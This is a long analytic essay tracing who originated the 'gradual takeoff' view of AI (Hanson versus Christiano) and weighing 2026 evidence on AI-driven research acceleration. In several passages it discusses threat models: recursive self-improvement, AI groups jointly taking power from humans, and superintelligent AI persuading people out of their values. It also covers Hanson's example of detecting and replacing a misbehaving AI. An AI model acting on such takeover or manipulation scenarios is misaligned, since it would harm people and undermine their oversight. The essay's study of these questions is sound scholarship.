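Max More also thought superintelligence might come in small steps, which is a version of Hanson's claim about innovation. In 1988 Moravec had described moving a human mind into a computer, though by 1994 Hanson was writing about such copies too. The use of economic history is the idea most clearly Hanson's own. He seems to have been the first to read De Long's data as a series of separate growth modes and to forecast the next mode from the earlier ones.

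### What Christiano had written by 2014

Christiano doubted a sudden local takeover well before his 2018 essay. In 2013 he argued with Yudkowsky online about whether faster economic growth makes AI more dangerous. He thought a very fast local foom was fairly unlikely, and Yudkowsky treated this as an old disagreement between them.

On 23 August 2014 Christiano set out a gradual view in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, on his blog Rational Altruist. He expected AI to speed up growth, push down wages, and allow goals other than human ones to shape the future. He added, "None of these changes are likely to occur in discrete jumps." In the main text, he wrote that the ideas about growth and wages "feature prominently" in Hanson's speculation about an economy of emulations. This acknowledgement is earlier and easier to find than Christiano's comments of 2018 and 2022.

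The post also has a lot in common with Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper of October 1998.

| Subject | Hanson, 1998 | Christiano, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World growth | Rises tenfold or more | Rises at least tenfold |
| Wages | Rise with computer power at first, then can fall as fast as computer prices | Fall, probably very far, but rise for a while for people whose work machines complement |
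| How AI arrives | "No special date"; computers take over one type of job after another | No discrete jumps |
| Comparison with horses | Carriages needed horses, and then cars replaced them | The same |
| Long-run growth data | De Long's, in a companion paper | De Long's |

Christiano credited Hanson with the ideas in the first two rows. The idea in the row about how AI arrives later became "slow takeoff", and Christiano gave his own reasons for it, which were that growth had been accelerating for a long time and that wages would begin to fall long before everyone became unemployable. So Christiano knew Hanson's economics of AI by 2014 and said so, but he did not say that he got the idea of continuity from Hanson. The comparison to horses suggests Hanson's influence but doesn't prove it, because Hanson had attributed the comparison to computer and robotics researchers.

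In an earlier 2014 post, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano used economics to reach a worry that Hanson didn't share. He argued that someone who owns 1% of the world's wealth today can't expect their heirs to share their values, but machines might keep their owners' values indefinitely. Whoever holds the wealth when machines take over the work might therefore hold it for a very long time, and some of those holders might be machines with alien values. Christiano compared this to Bostrom's idea of a world that ends in a "whimper" instead of a "bang", but did not mention Hanson.

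### Growth economics as a common source

Much of the resemblance would appear even if neither man had read the other, because standard growth models give this kind of result once machines can do human work. In Hanson's simplest version, the economy grows steadily at the rate

*g* = (*a* + *αh* + *γc*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

Here *a* is the growth of general technology (1% a year), *h* is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and *c* is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%, since their price halves every two years). The contributions to output are *α* = 0.25 for labour, *γ* = 0.02 for computers and *β* = 0.5 for other capital. With these figures, the economy grows 4.3% a year. When machines can do any human job, labour's contribution moves to computers, so *α* drops to zero and *γ* rises to 0.27. Growth then jumps to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every eighteen months.

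Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, moving a single percentage point from labour to computers makes steady growth impossible, and the growth rate rises without limit. He set the version aside because he wanted conservative estimates, but it is closer to Christiano's accelerating curve than Hanson's growth modes are. Christiano mentioned the same result in 2014 as a prediction of "naive economic models", without giving a source.

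Hanson and Christiano also read De Long's data differently, which counts against simple borrowing. Hanson saw separate modes of growth, while Christiano saw a growth rate that doubled after about every one and a half doublings of the economy. He estimated that the next doubling of the rate would take 40 years at the current pace, and that each one after that would take half as long as the last. The series 40 + 20 + 10 and so on adds up to 80 years, which would put infinite growth near the end of this century. Christiano didn't trust the extrapolation, and noted that growth had been below this trend for about fifty years. He concluded only that people shouldn't be surprised by much faster growth. If he had simply been following Hanson, he would probably have described the history in Hanson's way.

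In his June 1998 paper, Hanson wrote that investors race to be first, so somebody starts each project as soon as it looks barely worthwhile, even if everyone would gain by waiting. Christiano's commercial argument of 2018 also relied on investors moving early, in his case to profit from a weaker AI. But Hanson was explaining why very profitable projects need not raise growth, while Christiano was explaining why AI would not arrive suddenly. Such races are familiar in economics, and Christiano could easily have thought of this one himself.

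### Carl Shulman and private conversation

Christiano wrote in 2014 that he had picked up many of his points from Carl Shulman, and that most of them were "much older". Shulman is the most likely link between the 2008 debate and the later gradualists. He wrote two guest posts for the debate, and Davidson later thanked him too. One reader of the 2013 argument wanted Shulman to moderate while Christiano and Yudkowsky worked through their disagreement.

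Shulman could have given Christiano Hanson's way of thinking about AI as an economic problem, but he had less reason to pass on Hanson's view on locality, which he had criticized.

Grace remarked that the evidence was often in personal conversations, which shows how hard it is to trace ideas in a small field where people talk constantly. She did not say where her own doubts about sudden progress came from. She found none of the arguments for it that compelling, but suspected she was missing something because so many people who had thought about it expected a local takeoff.

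Nobody can tell from public texts what Shulman told Christiano, or whether Christiano already expected a gradual takeoff when he first read Hanson. Christiano may not know either, because people often remember an argument but forget who made it, and someone who hears it from a friend may never learn where the friend got it.

### Reasoning alone

Christiano certainly did a lot of the reasoning himself. In the 2013 exchange he objected to how Yudkowsky thought about the future. He said that anyone who had reasoned like that in 1800 or 1900 would almost certainly have reached crazy conclusions, and that people should rarely expect to foresee the particular events on which everything depends. This resembles Hanson's preference for past trends over theories of how minds work, but Christiano presented it as his own judgement.

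In December 2021 he explained to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, how he estimated the speed of takeoff. He said the cost of getting the same result from an AI system halves in roughly a year. That hardly matters while AI does little of the world's work, but once AI systems can replace researchers and other workers, running twice as many of them is like having twice as many people. He thought bottlenecks would reduce the effect, but not enough to stretch takeoff over decades. Filan called this an "endogenous growth story", in which the economy produces its own technological progress, or recursive self-improvement by a whole society.

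The calculation doesn't depend on anything from Hanson, except perhaps the idea of treating AI as labour, which is much older than either of them. But it doesn't show where Christiano's belief came from, because people often find their best reasons for a view after adopting it. On balance, Hanson probably influenced how Christiano thought about the economics of AI, while Christiano worked out most of his case for continuity himself or in conversation.

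### Merton on multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases, 179 of which involved two discoverers. He reasoned that people who face the same problem with the same knowledge tend to find the same answer. He suspected that many discoveries credited to one person would have had more discoverers if the others hadn't stopped work when the first person published.

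By Merton's reasoning, the resemblance between Hanson's view and Christiano's is weak evidence of borrowing, since both knew some growth economics and both were answering Yudkowsky. But Merton's cases involved people who didn't know about each other's work, and Christiano knew about Hanson's. Even if Christiano reached the conclusion independently, he could have mentioned that Hanson had published it.

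Merton also explained, in 1957, why scientists care so much about being first. Once they publish a discovery, anyone can use it, so recognition is almost the only thing they still own. The first person to publish an idea therefore deserves acknowledgement, whether or not later authors learned it from them, but not credit for arguments those authors added. So Hanson deserves a mention in any history of gradual takeoff, and by the same standard he would have to acknowledge More on locality.

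In 1968 Merton described another pattern, the Matthew effect: when two people make the same discovery, the better known tends to get the credit. Among alignment researchers in 2018, Christiano was probably better known than Hanson, since he worked on their problems every day.

### Who changed people's minds

The readers who moved towards continuous takeoff in 2018 credited Christiano's essay, including its section on chimps, which did not obviously draw on Hanson. Hanson's arguments had been public for ten years by then, and Grace still thought the debate had changed few minds. If Hanson persuaded many people in the field, he probably did so indirectly, by influencing a few of those who later wrote for it.

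Hanson had an easier audience in 1998. On 17 September he told the mailing list that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth". Yudkowsky objected that plenty of others agreed with him, but it seems few of them were speaking up. Sudden takeoff later became the usual assumption among people who had come to worry about AI partly because of Yudkowsky, and Christiano set out to persuade those people.

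Christiano had only partly succeeded by the end of 2021. He told Filan that he expected one to five years between AI that doubled human productivity and AI that made human workers obsolete. Most people outside the field would have found that absurdly short, but he thought it was probably longer than most people who worried about alignment expected.

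## Whether events have supported the gradualist view

Leaving Hanson out of the story matters more if he was right in 2008 about what others argued in 2018. Only the claims he shared with the later gradualists are relevant here, not his expectation that brain emulations would come first or his 2019 view that human-level AI was at least a century away. Both of those look wrong, the second because some forecasters now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

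### Faster progress and sudden progress

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

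OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to be useful. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

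A trend can speed up without a discontinuity, since each model can still be only slightly better than the last. At OpenAI's old pace, ten years of progress would have lowered the loss by 0.22. If a single model had achieved this, it would be a large jump. At the new pace, the same drop takes about seventeen months, with several models along the way.

The distinction depends partly on how often a company trains models. If OpenAI had released nothing for two years and then produced a model on the new trend, AI Impacts' method would record a jump of about twelve years. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suspects that a backlog did build up, writing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research at about the same time. Grace's historical study also gives a reason for caution, because it found that sharp changes in growth rate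 usually coincided with jumps.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two of those models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artifact, and the company acknowledged that it had tested the models on a small amount of text.

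The best recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes it as the product of two unusually fast months. If the title's figure is right, Mythos was about six months ahead of trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, granted that the public models could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that pattern, because they kept improving at the faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thought the data fitted a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

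Six months is far less than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted. But ten years is a very high threshold in a field that moves this fast. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, so a ten-year jump would have meant going from AlphaGo to Mythos in one step. The evidence counts against a jump of that size but is much less informative about smaller jumps that might still be dangerous.

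### Small innovations

Hanson had proposed testing lumpiness by varying a system's design separately from the effort put into it. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

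This fits Hanson's view fairly well. He said in 2019 that a design making a system ten or a hundred times better would count against him, and six years of improvements to published recipes did not add up to a tenfold gain. Better data is also close to what he called content, the many small pieces that a system accumulates. But the experiment starts after the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and leaves out reinforcement learning. Those are two of the most likely places to find a big innovation.

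Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. But several things changed within a few months, including more computing power for each answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so it is hard to credit the speedup to one insight. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had expected much larger training runs might bring very fast progress in 2025, but that progress was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

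### AI that improves AI

Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI has already been speeding up AI research for some months without runaway self-improvement, which supports Christiano's prediction.

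The speed-up for researchers is probably much larger than the speed-up in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubled pace. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, researchers have to find better algorithms two to three times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that it mattered about as much as their own work, which means that algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, which raised her rough estimate to ten times.

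That calculation also gives Hanson some support. He argued in 1998 that when one input gets cheap, the others become bottlenecks, and in the calculation a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace. But Cotra also warned that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) was less sure. In *Updates from METR report*, he thought METR's findings counted against the most extreme bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power might still limit progress to several times today's pace.

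Gradual progress has also been harder to foresee than one might hope, and it gives people a chance to prepare only if they notice it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimate implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

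### Gaps between the laboratories

No AI company has come close to outgrowing the rest of the world, and the leading company has changed. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong writer compared the companies' progress on the Epoch index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI pulled ahead. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. The writer suspected that Anthropic had benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

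If so, METR's figures are weaker evidence of self-improvement but better evidence for Hanson's picture of locality, in which one firm finds something valuable, gains a lead, and loses it when a rival learns to do the same. The delay of about a year matches the longest lead Hanson could easily imagine for the first firm to emulate a brain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, which also suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up.

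Hanson's argument relied on leaks to keep competitors close, and the companies are trying hard to prevent them. Anthropic made METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures showed competitors where the company stood. Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data, then published Anthropic's curve. Both men released the figures to help companies agree on safety limits, so this was a deliberate exchange rather than the kind of leak Hanson had in mind.

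Leaks may still happen. Lifland and colleagues thought China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and maybe the model itself. Unreleased models also make the true gaps hard to judge. dprkay found two cases in which an unreleased Anthropic model had the same date as a public one, and estimated the difference at about three weeks of progress. But a company that stopped releasing its best models could build a much longer lead before outsiders noticed.

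A lead of a given length also matters more as progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, being twelve months behind is like being twenty-four months behind at the old pace. Close competition so far therefore gives only modest support to Hanson's claim about what happens once a company can automate nearly all of its research.

### Economic growth

By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Neither has happened yet. At the 3% annual growth he took as normal, output rises by about 13% in four years. People who expect little from AI would predict much the same growth today. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that some of them think AGI will only keep growth in the leading economies at around 2% a year for a while longer.

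The AI industry is growing extremely fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated the annual revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. One can use this revenue as a rough proxy for AI's economic output and ask what would happen if each year's growth rate continued until AI dominated the economy, while everything else grew at 3%.

| Year | Revenue growth | World growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling, at that pace | Christiano's test |
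| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 3.2 times | 102% | Slow, narrowly |
| 2025 | 4.7 times | 53% | Fast |
| 2026, annualised | 8 times | 31% | Fast |

Revenue growth would probably slow long before then, and revenue can differ a lot from the value customers receive, so these are not forecasts. But they show that Christiano could turn out to be wrong by his own test even if AI's output never jumps. Hanson's claim about locality would still hold if many firms shared the growth.

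In a LessWrong exchange from about 2025, one commenter argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense had not started, because AI had made no discernible difference to world output, so there had been little chance to learn whether it would be slow. Another replied that takeoff had begun under conditions nobody had modelled, with AI that wasn't AGI but was already better than most people at some things and was making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The first commenter answered that Christiano had expected the most powerful AI to arrive in a world that AI had already changed drastically, so anyone who thought takeoff was under way, or expected AGI within a few years, was predicting a fast takeoff.

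The sceptic's argument has become more pressing. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If growth stays near 3% through 2026, world output would have to rise by 83% in 2027 to complete a four-year doubling by then. AI arriving that soon would leave almost no time for the years of upheaval Christiano expected beforehand. But companies might take years to put such AI to use, and output might then pass his doubling test anyway. The takeoff would then count as slow even though the AI came before the upheaval.

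Others expect AI to take longer to reach that level. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates of the longest task AI could complete were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If ordinary work is that much harder to automate than the benchmarks suggest, the economy still has time to change before the strongest AI arrives.

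### Two verdicts on Hanson

Members of the community disagree about Hanson. One commenter wrote that his expectation of a gradual takeoff had been "way more correct" than Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden one, but acknowledged some abrupt transitions in AI. The commenter who called Hanson's views "increasingly silly" thought the debate had moved past him.

The harsher commenter, writing in 2023 or later, was closer to Hanson on the shape of progress than the word "silly" suggests. They expected AI to take a little over three years to go from automating 20% of research and development to automating all of it, which is much slower than a foom that takes hours or days. They described their view as like Cotra's and Davidson's with different numbers, and thought several groups might share the lead.

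They disagreed with him about what would follow. They expected AI groups to cooperate in taking power from humans even if the groups competed with each other, much as colonial powers fought each other while conquering everyone else. They remembered Hanson saying that takeoff might last only a couple of years, and didn't understand why he was so confident that AI would be widely distributed and would respect property rights throughout, or that people would retire peacefully.

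The two verdicts are compatible, since a person can think Hanson was right that AI would improve step by step at many competing firms but badly wrong about how soon AI would matter and how safe it would be. The favourable verdict is also a little early, because Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving itself, and as of December 2026 people still direct that work.

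## What the pattern of credit shows about how the community treats dissent

Hanson's name is easy to find in this community's writing, but it appears much more in some places than others. Christiano named him in comments but not in the post itself, writers on definitions and long-run growth mentioned his work on those subjects, and most of the others brought him up as a critic. AI Impacts introduced its 2019 interview with Hanson by saying that he "famously disagrees" with the theory that AI will arrive suddenly and in one place, though the group had already published its own doubts that the arrival would be sudden.

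At least five explanations fit some of this, and several could be true together.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
| --- | --- |
| Bloggers cite loosely, whoever the author is | They leave out Yudkowsky and their own allies about as often as Hanson |
| People accept an argument more readily from a trusted insider | An argument that failed when Hanson made it succeeds when an insider makes it |
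| Gradualism became acceptable once it no longer meant that safety work could wait | People who resist Hanson argue mostly with his advice to wait |
| The idea spread once Christiano separated it from brain emulations | Hanson's arguments do better when he leaves emulations out |
| Christiano simply had a better argument | People who already knew Hanson's case change their minds, and can say what changed them |

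### Whom writers bother to name

Hanson was not the only person AI Impacts carelessly left uncredited in 2018. Its list of arguments for a jump also leaves out Good and Yudkowsky. The habit was common enough for one writer to apologize to anyone who might have come up with the same arguments earlier. The writer had left *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, in a drafts folder from August 2017 until 2019, then posted it as it was, without adding citations. Readers didn't demand much more. One commenter praised the student summary from Berkeley as "well-referenced", though it traced the takeoff dispute to 2018.

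If the gradualists had only been careless, though, they would have left out names more or less at random, and they didn't quite do that. Christiano's essay links to Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) thanks 27 people besides Shulman for feedback, including Christiano, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares but not Hanson. This is weak evidence, because someone who never commented on a draft wouldn't expect to be thanked.

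Hanson's own posts are a better test, since he had no reason to play down his own side. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he named Yudkowsky and Bostrom, both of whom he was arguing against. He named the same two men in June 2022, when he wrote that he was "honestly puzzled" why so many experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios but still thought AI risk terribly important to work on. He did not name Christiano or any other gradualist, although Christiano was probably the best known of those experts and had argued with him directly three years earlier.

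So Hanson left Christiano out of his account of the debate, much as Christiano had left out Hanson. Both named the people they wanted to refute, which is fairly natural in a blog post and slights no one. But this habit is awkward for dissenters such as Hanson. People kept naming him for his advice to wait, which they still wanted to refute, and had less reason to name him for gradualism, which many of them now shared.

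### Two other ideas that moved inside

Early writers on AI risk worried mainly about AI with the wrong goals, and much less about bad people using AI that obeyed them. By 2019 the second worry had become respectable, and Adamczewski listed it among the newer arguments, along with war between great powers and competition that erodes human values. He named Christiano and Grace for the gradual version of the alignment problem, but for these other risks he wrote in his summary only that "others have proposed" them.

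A commenter replied that some people in 2010 surely thought misuse was the main danger, but didn't name any either. The commenter suggested that perhaps these people hadn't changed anyone's mind and were just "inside the fence more than before". If misuse had early champions, they have received less credit than Hanson. And if the commenter is right, some of the apparent change in the community's views is really a change in its membership. Hanson's history is odder because he started inside. His view of takeoff became more acceptable over the same years in which he came to feel that he was no longer part of the conversation.

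It is easier to identify who championed the importance of raw computing power early on. Moravec forecast human-level AI from trends in computing in 1988. Yudkowsky put much more weight on architecture and insight, and later wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity general systems needed and how fast they improved with more computing power. When Cotra's model made forecasting from computing power popular again, Yudkowsky brought up Moravec, in 2021, as an early example of the method going wrong. Hanson, too, has often been mentioned by his opponents.

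Neither case closely matches Hanson's. The concern about misuse had no single author, and Moravec didn't spend two months debating Yudkowsky on a shared blog. A proper test would list the main objections raised against Yudkowsky's circle around 2008, identify those the field later accepted, and count how often later writers named the objector. Hanson's case was chosen because the credit looked odd, and alone it can't show how this community usually treats its critics or whether it treats them worse than an academic department would.

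### Was Hanson an outsider?

Hanson is an unusual outsider. He shared the blog that LessWrong grew out of, and members of the site later compiled an anthology of more than 120 of his posts, including several against foom, after someone offered a bounty for it. In the comments, readers called him one of the site's "intellectual fathers", and one said he was the first thinker who had greatly influenced them after they had believed he was completely wrong.

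Hanson had less standing on AI risk. In an argument about expert opinion, one commenter wrote that most of those who had really engaged with the arguments, "maybe everyone but Hanson", believed that AI posed a serious existential risk. The commenter granted that Hanson understood the arguments, but also made him a lone exception whom readers could safely set aside. Another commenter objected that they too had engaged with the arguments, remained sceptical of the main ones, and didn't think this unusual among people who work on the problem.

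The clearest sign that people trusted Christiano more is in the 2019 thread under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Hanson had argued that without a foom there was little reason to hurry. The author appealed to Christiano's judgement rather than to any of his arguments, pointing out that Christiano didn't consider foom very likely, almost certainly understood the trade-offs Hanson had raised, and still thought alignment urgent.

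Hanson replied that people in most research areas want more money for their area, so others can't make a habit of believing them. The author answered that Christiano could earn more in another line of work and was spending his own money on other people's alignment research. By then they were discussing whom to believe rather than AI. This was partly understandable, because people rely heavily on reputation when nobody has a good argument. The author admitted to knowing of no really good argument that AGI would arrive within a few decades, and thought most people relied on intuition or surveys.

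That exchange was about urgency, though. On continuity, the nearest thing to a natural experiment is AI Impacts' reply about feedback loops, which closely resembles the one Hanson gave in 2008. Readers received AI Impacts' version much better. But AI Impacts published it alongside about ten other replies and years of research on historical trends, so authorship wasn't the only difference. Hanson's reputation for provocation may also have put off some readers.

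Insiders don't always get the credit either. Paul Christiano had proposed a scheme for paying for good works after they have succeeded, but Scott Alexander titled an article on the idea "Lewis Carroll Invented Retroactive Public Goods Funding In 1894". *Paul Christiano*, an entry in an unofficial index to Alexander's blog, lists the article among those that mention him. Alexander's title shows that people in this community can trace an idea a long way back when they enjoy doing so.

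### Emulations

If brain emulations were what put people off, Hanson's arguments should have been better received when he left emulations out, as he did several times. His 2017 post relies on his comparison between AI and the firms and nations that people already keep under control. His 2022 post doesn't mention emulations. In it, he asks readers to imagine an AI that schedules rides for a taxi firm. If the AI stopped sending cars to where the passengers were, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI running an army could do more damage before its government cut off supplies, but Hanson compares this to a coup, which people already know how to guard against.

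Neither post seems to have persuaded many people, even though both left out emulations. By then, however, readers had good reason to associate Hanson with emulations. In *The Age of Em* he had put the chance that the book would be a useful guide to the future at 5% or more. In July 2019 he raised this to 80% and offered to bet at even odds. He was committing himself further to emulations while most people in alignment were focused on machine learning. Someone who expected machine learning to reach human-level AI first could reasonably have decided that Hanson was focusing on the wrong technology.

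This probably explains some of the later neglect, including Alexander's remark that Hanson's position had become less relevant. It explains less about Christiano, who objected in 2018 to Hanson's claims about messiness and many parts, not to emulations.

### A better argument

Alexander's account is useful here because he read the 2008 debate as it happened. Fourteen years later, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Christiano had convinced him not to put too much weight on the comparison between chimps and humans. He explained Christiano's reply by imagining a company that designs brilliant products but sells almost none of them because it has never had a sales department. When the chief executive notices and hires some salespeople, sales jump from nearly zero to millions overnight. Such a leap can happen only if the chief executive has ignored an obvious way to make money for years, and AI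 companies are unlikely to do that.

Hanson had also answered the chimp comparison. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought humans had made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge through culture. Yudkowsky found a reply in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The program learned Go by playing against itself, without using human knowledge of the game, and within days was stronger than earlier versions that had studied human games. This weakens the case that the need to accumulate culture would prevent a sudden gain in ability.

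AlphaGo Zero weakens Christiano's answer much less, because his answer is about what evolution was selecting for and doesn't depend on culture being hard to replace. He had the stronger argument on this point, at least, and several readers said this was the point that shifted their views.

Christiano's manner may also have helped. One reviewer thought the essay's claims were closer to opinions, and praised it more for being charitable to people who disagreed. Other readers were moved by a graph of the two kinds of takeoff that Raemon had drawn in the comments. One wanted to nominate the post for an award more for the graph than for the essay.

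All of this is hard to separate from the passage of time. Between 2008 and 2018, neural networks started to work, new people joined the field, and both the argument and the person making it changed. People who are persuaded usually say the argument was good, whatever else made them willing to listen. A better argument would explain why people cite Christiano, but not why they would leave out Hanson, who had argued for the same side first.

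### Where Merton's ideas fit badly

Besides multiple discovery, Merton described obliteration by incorporation, in which an originator can lose credit without anyone acting dishonestly. An idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source, and newcomers who learn it from them never find out that it had one. For example, biologists don't usually cite Watson and Crick when they mention the double helix.

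Gradual takeoff never became familiar enough for obliteration, in which an idea is so widely accepted that people stop crediting its source. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay arguing that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, describes fast takeoff as still "top of mind" in AI circles. Under obliteration, Christiano's name should also have disappeared, and it hasn't. Hanson's name has even become a label. Barnett wrote of "Hansonian" takeoff, and Yudkowsky in 2017 placed himself on a "Yudkowsky-Hanson spectrum". Merton considered having something named after you one of the highest forms of recognition in science.

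Merton's idea of the palimpsestic syndrome fits better. In *On the Shoulders of Giants* (1965), he described people who credit a thought to whoever introduced them to it, and named the habit after manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and wrote over. The further reading for *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* includes "Paul Christiano's original post", and a newcomer could easily take "original" to mean that the idea started there. The fit isn't perfect, because Merton had in mind someone who passes on a known idea, and Christiano added his own arguments.

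Readers can also give Hanson too much credit. Merton used the word "adumbrationism" for reading a new idea into old texts that barely hint at it. Claiming that Hanson's work already contained Christiano's reply about chimps would be an example.

The Matthew effect, by which better-known people get more of the credit, does not easily explain why Christiano was credited over Hanson. Hanson, a professor with a popular blog and a book about the future, was better known to the wider public. The effect favours Christiano only if one counts reputation among alignment researchers, who also knew of Hanson. It better explains what happened after 2018, when people cited "Takeoff speeds" partly because everyone else did. Merton's own paper on the effect shows how easily credit can be misassigned. He relied so heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates that he later said she should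 have been his co-author.

### The premise without the conclusion

The remaining explanation, and the one that reflects worst on the community, is that it accepted gradualism only once gradualism no longer threatened its work. Hanson made the threat explicit in 2017, when he tied the case for early safety research to foom. The only other main reason he saw for society to worry so early was a wish to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one, which he thought very hard to do and not obviously worthwhile.

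Other people had made the same connection from the opposite direction. One commenter observed that people rarely state the inference outright, but imply it whenever they dismiss superintelligence solely because a hard takeoff seems unrealistic. To someone already worried about AI, gradualism must have looked like an excuse for doing nothing. It would have looked different coming from Christiano, who was plainly worried too.

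Accepting the premise but rejecting the conclusion is not necessarily a fault, because the conclusion may not follow. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* gives four reasons why it might not. Property rights may not protect people from AIs that are far more capable than they are. Safe AI may cost more to build and run, and so never catch up with unsafe AI already in use. AI's share of the economy may grow slowly by machine standards but quickly by human ones. And a superintelligent AI may be able to talk people out of their values. None of these requires one system to outgrow the rest of the world.

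Hanson answered that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time, so it makes sense to save money now and spend it when the problem is clearer. Several people doubted this. One, drawing on experience with software, guessed that a project's output is the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule (using base-ten logarithms), ten programmers working for ten years produce 10 units, while a thousand programmers working for one year produce 3, so the shorter project uses ten times as much labour for less than a third of the output. A commenter thought AI safety might be more like a problem that needs one breakthrough a small team could make. In that case, a hundred separate teams would have many more chances of finding it, which supports Hanson's view.

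Someone else started from Hanson's view of warnings and still didn't want to wait. They argued that if foom and gradual progress are equally likely, and gradual progress will bring ten times as much funding once the danger is obvious, then today's money should go towards preparing for foom, because nobody will get a later chance to fund that work. A reader of Adamczewski's summary had the impression that many people in the field reasoned roughly like this, and thought a sudden jump less than 50% likely but worth preparing for.

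When the author pressed him, Hanson fell back on an argument about timing. Christiano had estimated about a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, and about a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. They look much less extreme in December 2026. Hanson's advice to wait had thus depended on two claims, that AGI was far away and that there would be no foom, and Christiano could consistently accept one and reject the other.

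Gradualism also changed some people's work. Alexander thought that the slower a takeoff someone expects, the less they should try to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, people generally treat slow takeoff as the safer kind. The field also accepted gradualists who were fairly relaxed. Rohin Shah wrote in a draft for his newsletter that he expected people to handle misaligned AI if it came gradually. He based this mostly on "meta-level faith in humanity", and he wanted a detailed account of how they would do it, which he didn't have. Hanson went further and thought most of the field's effort was premature.

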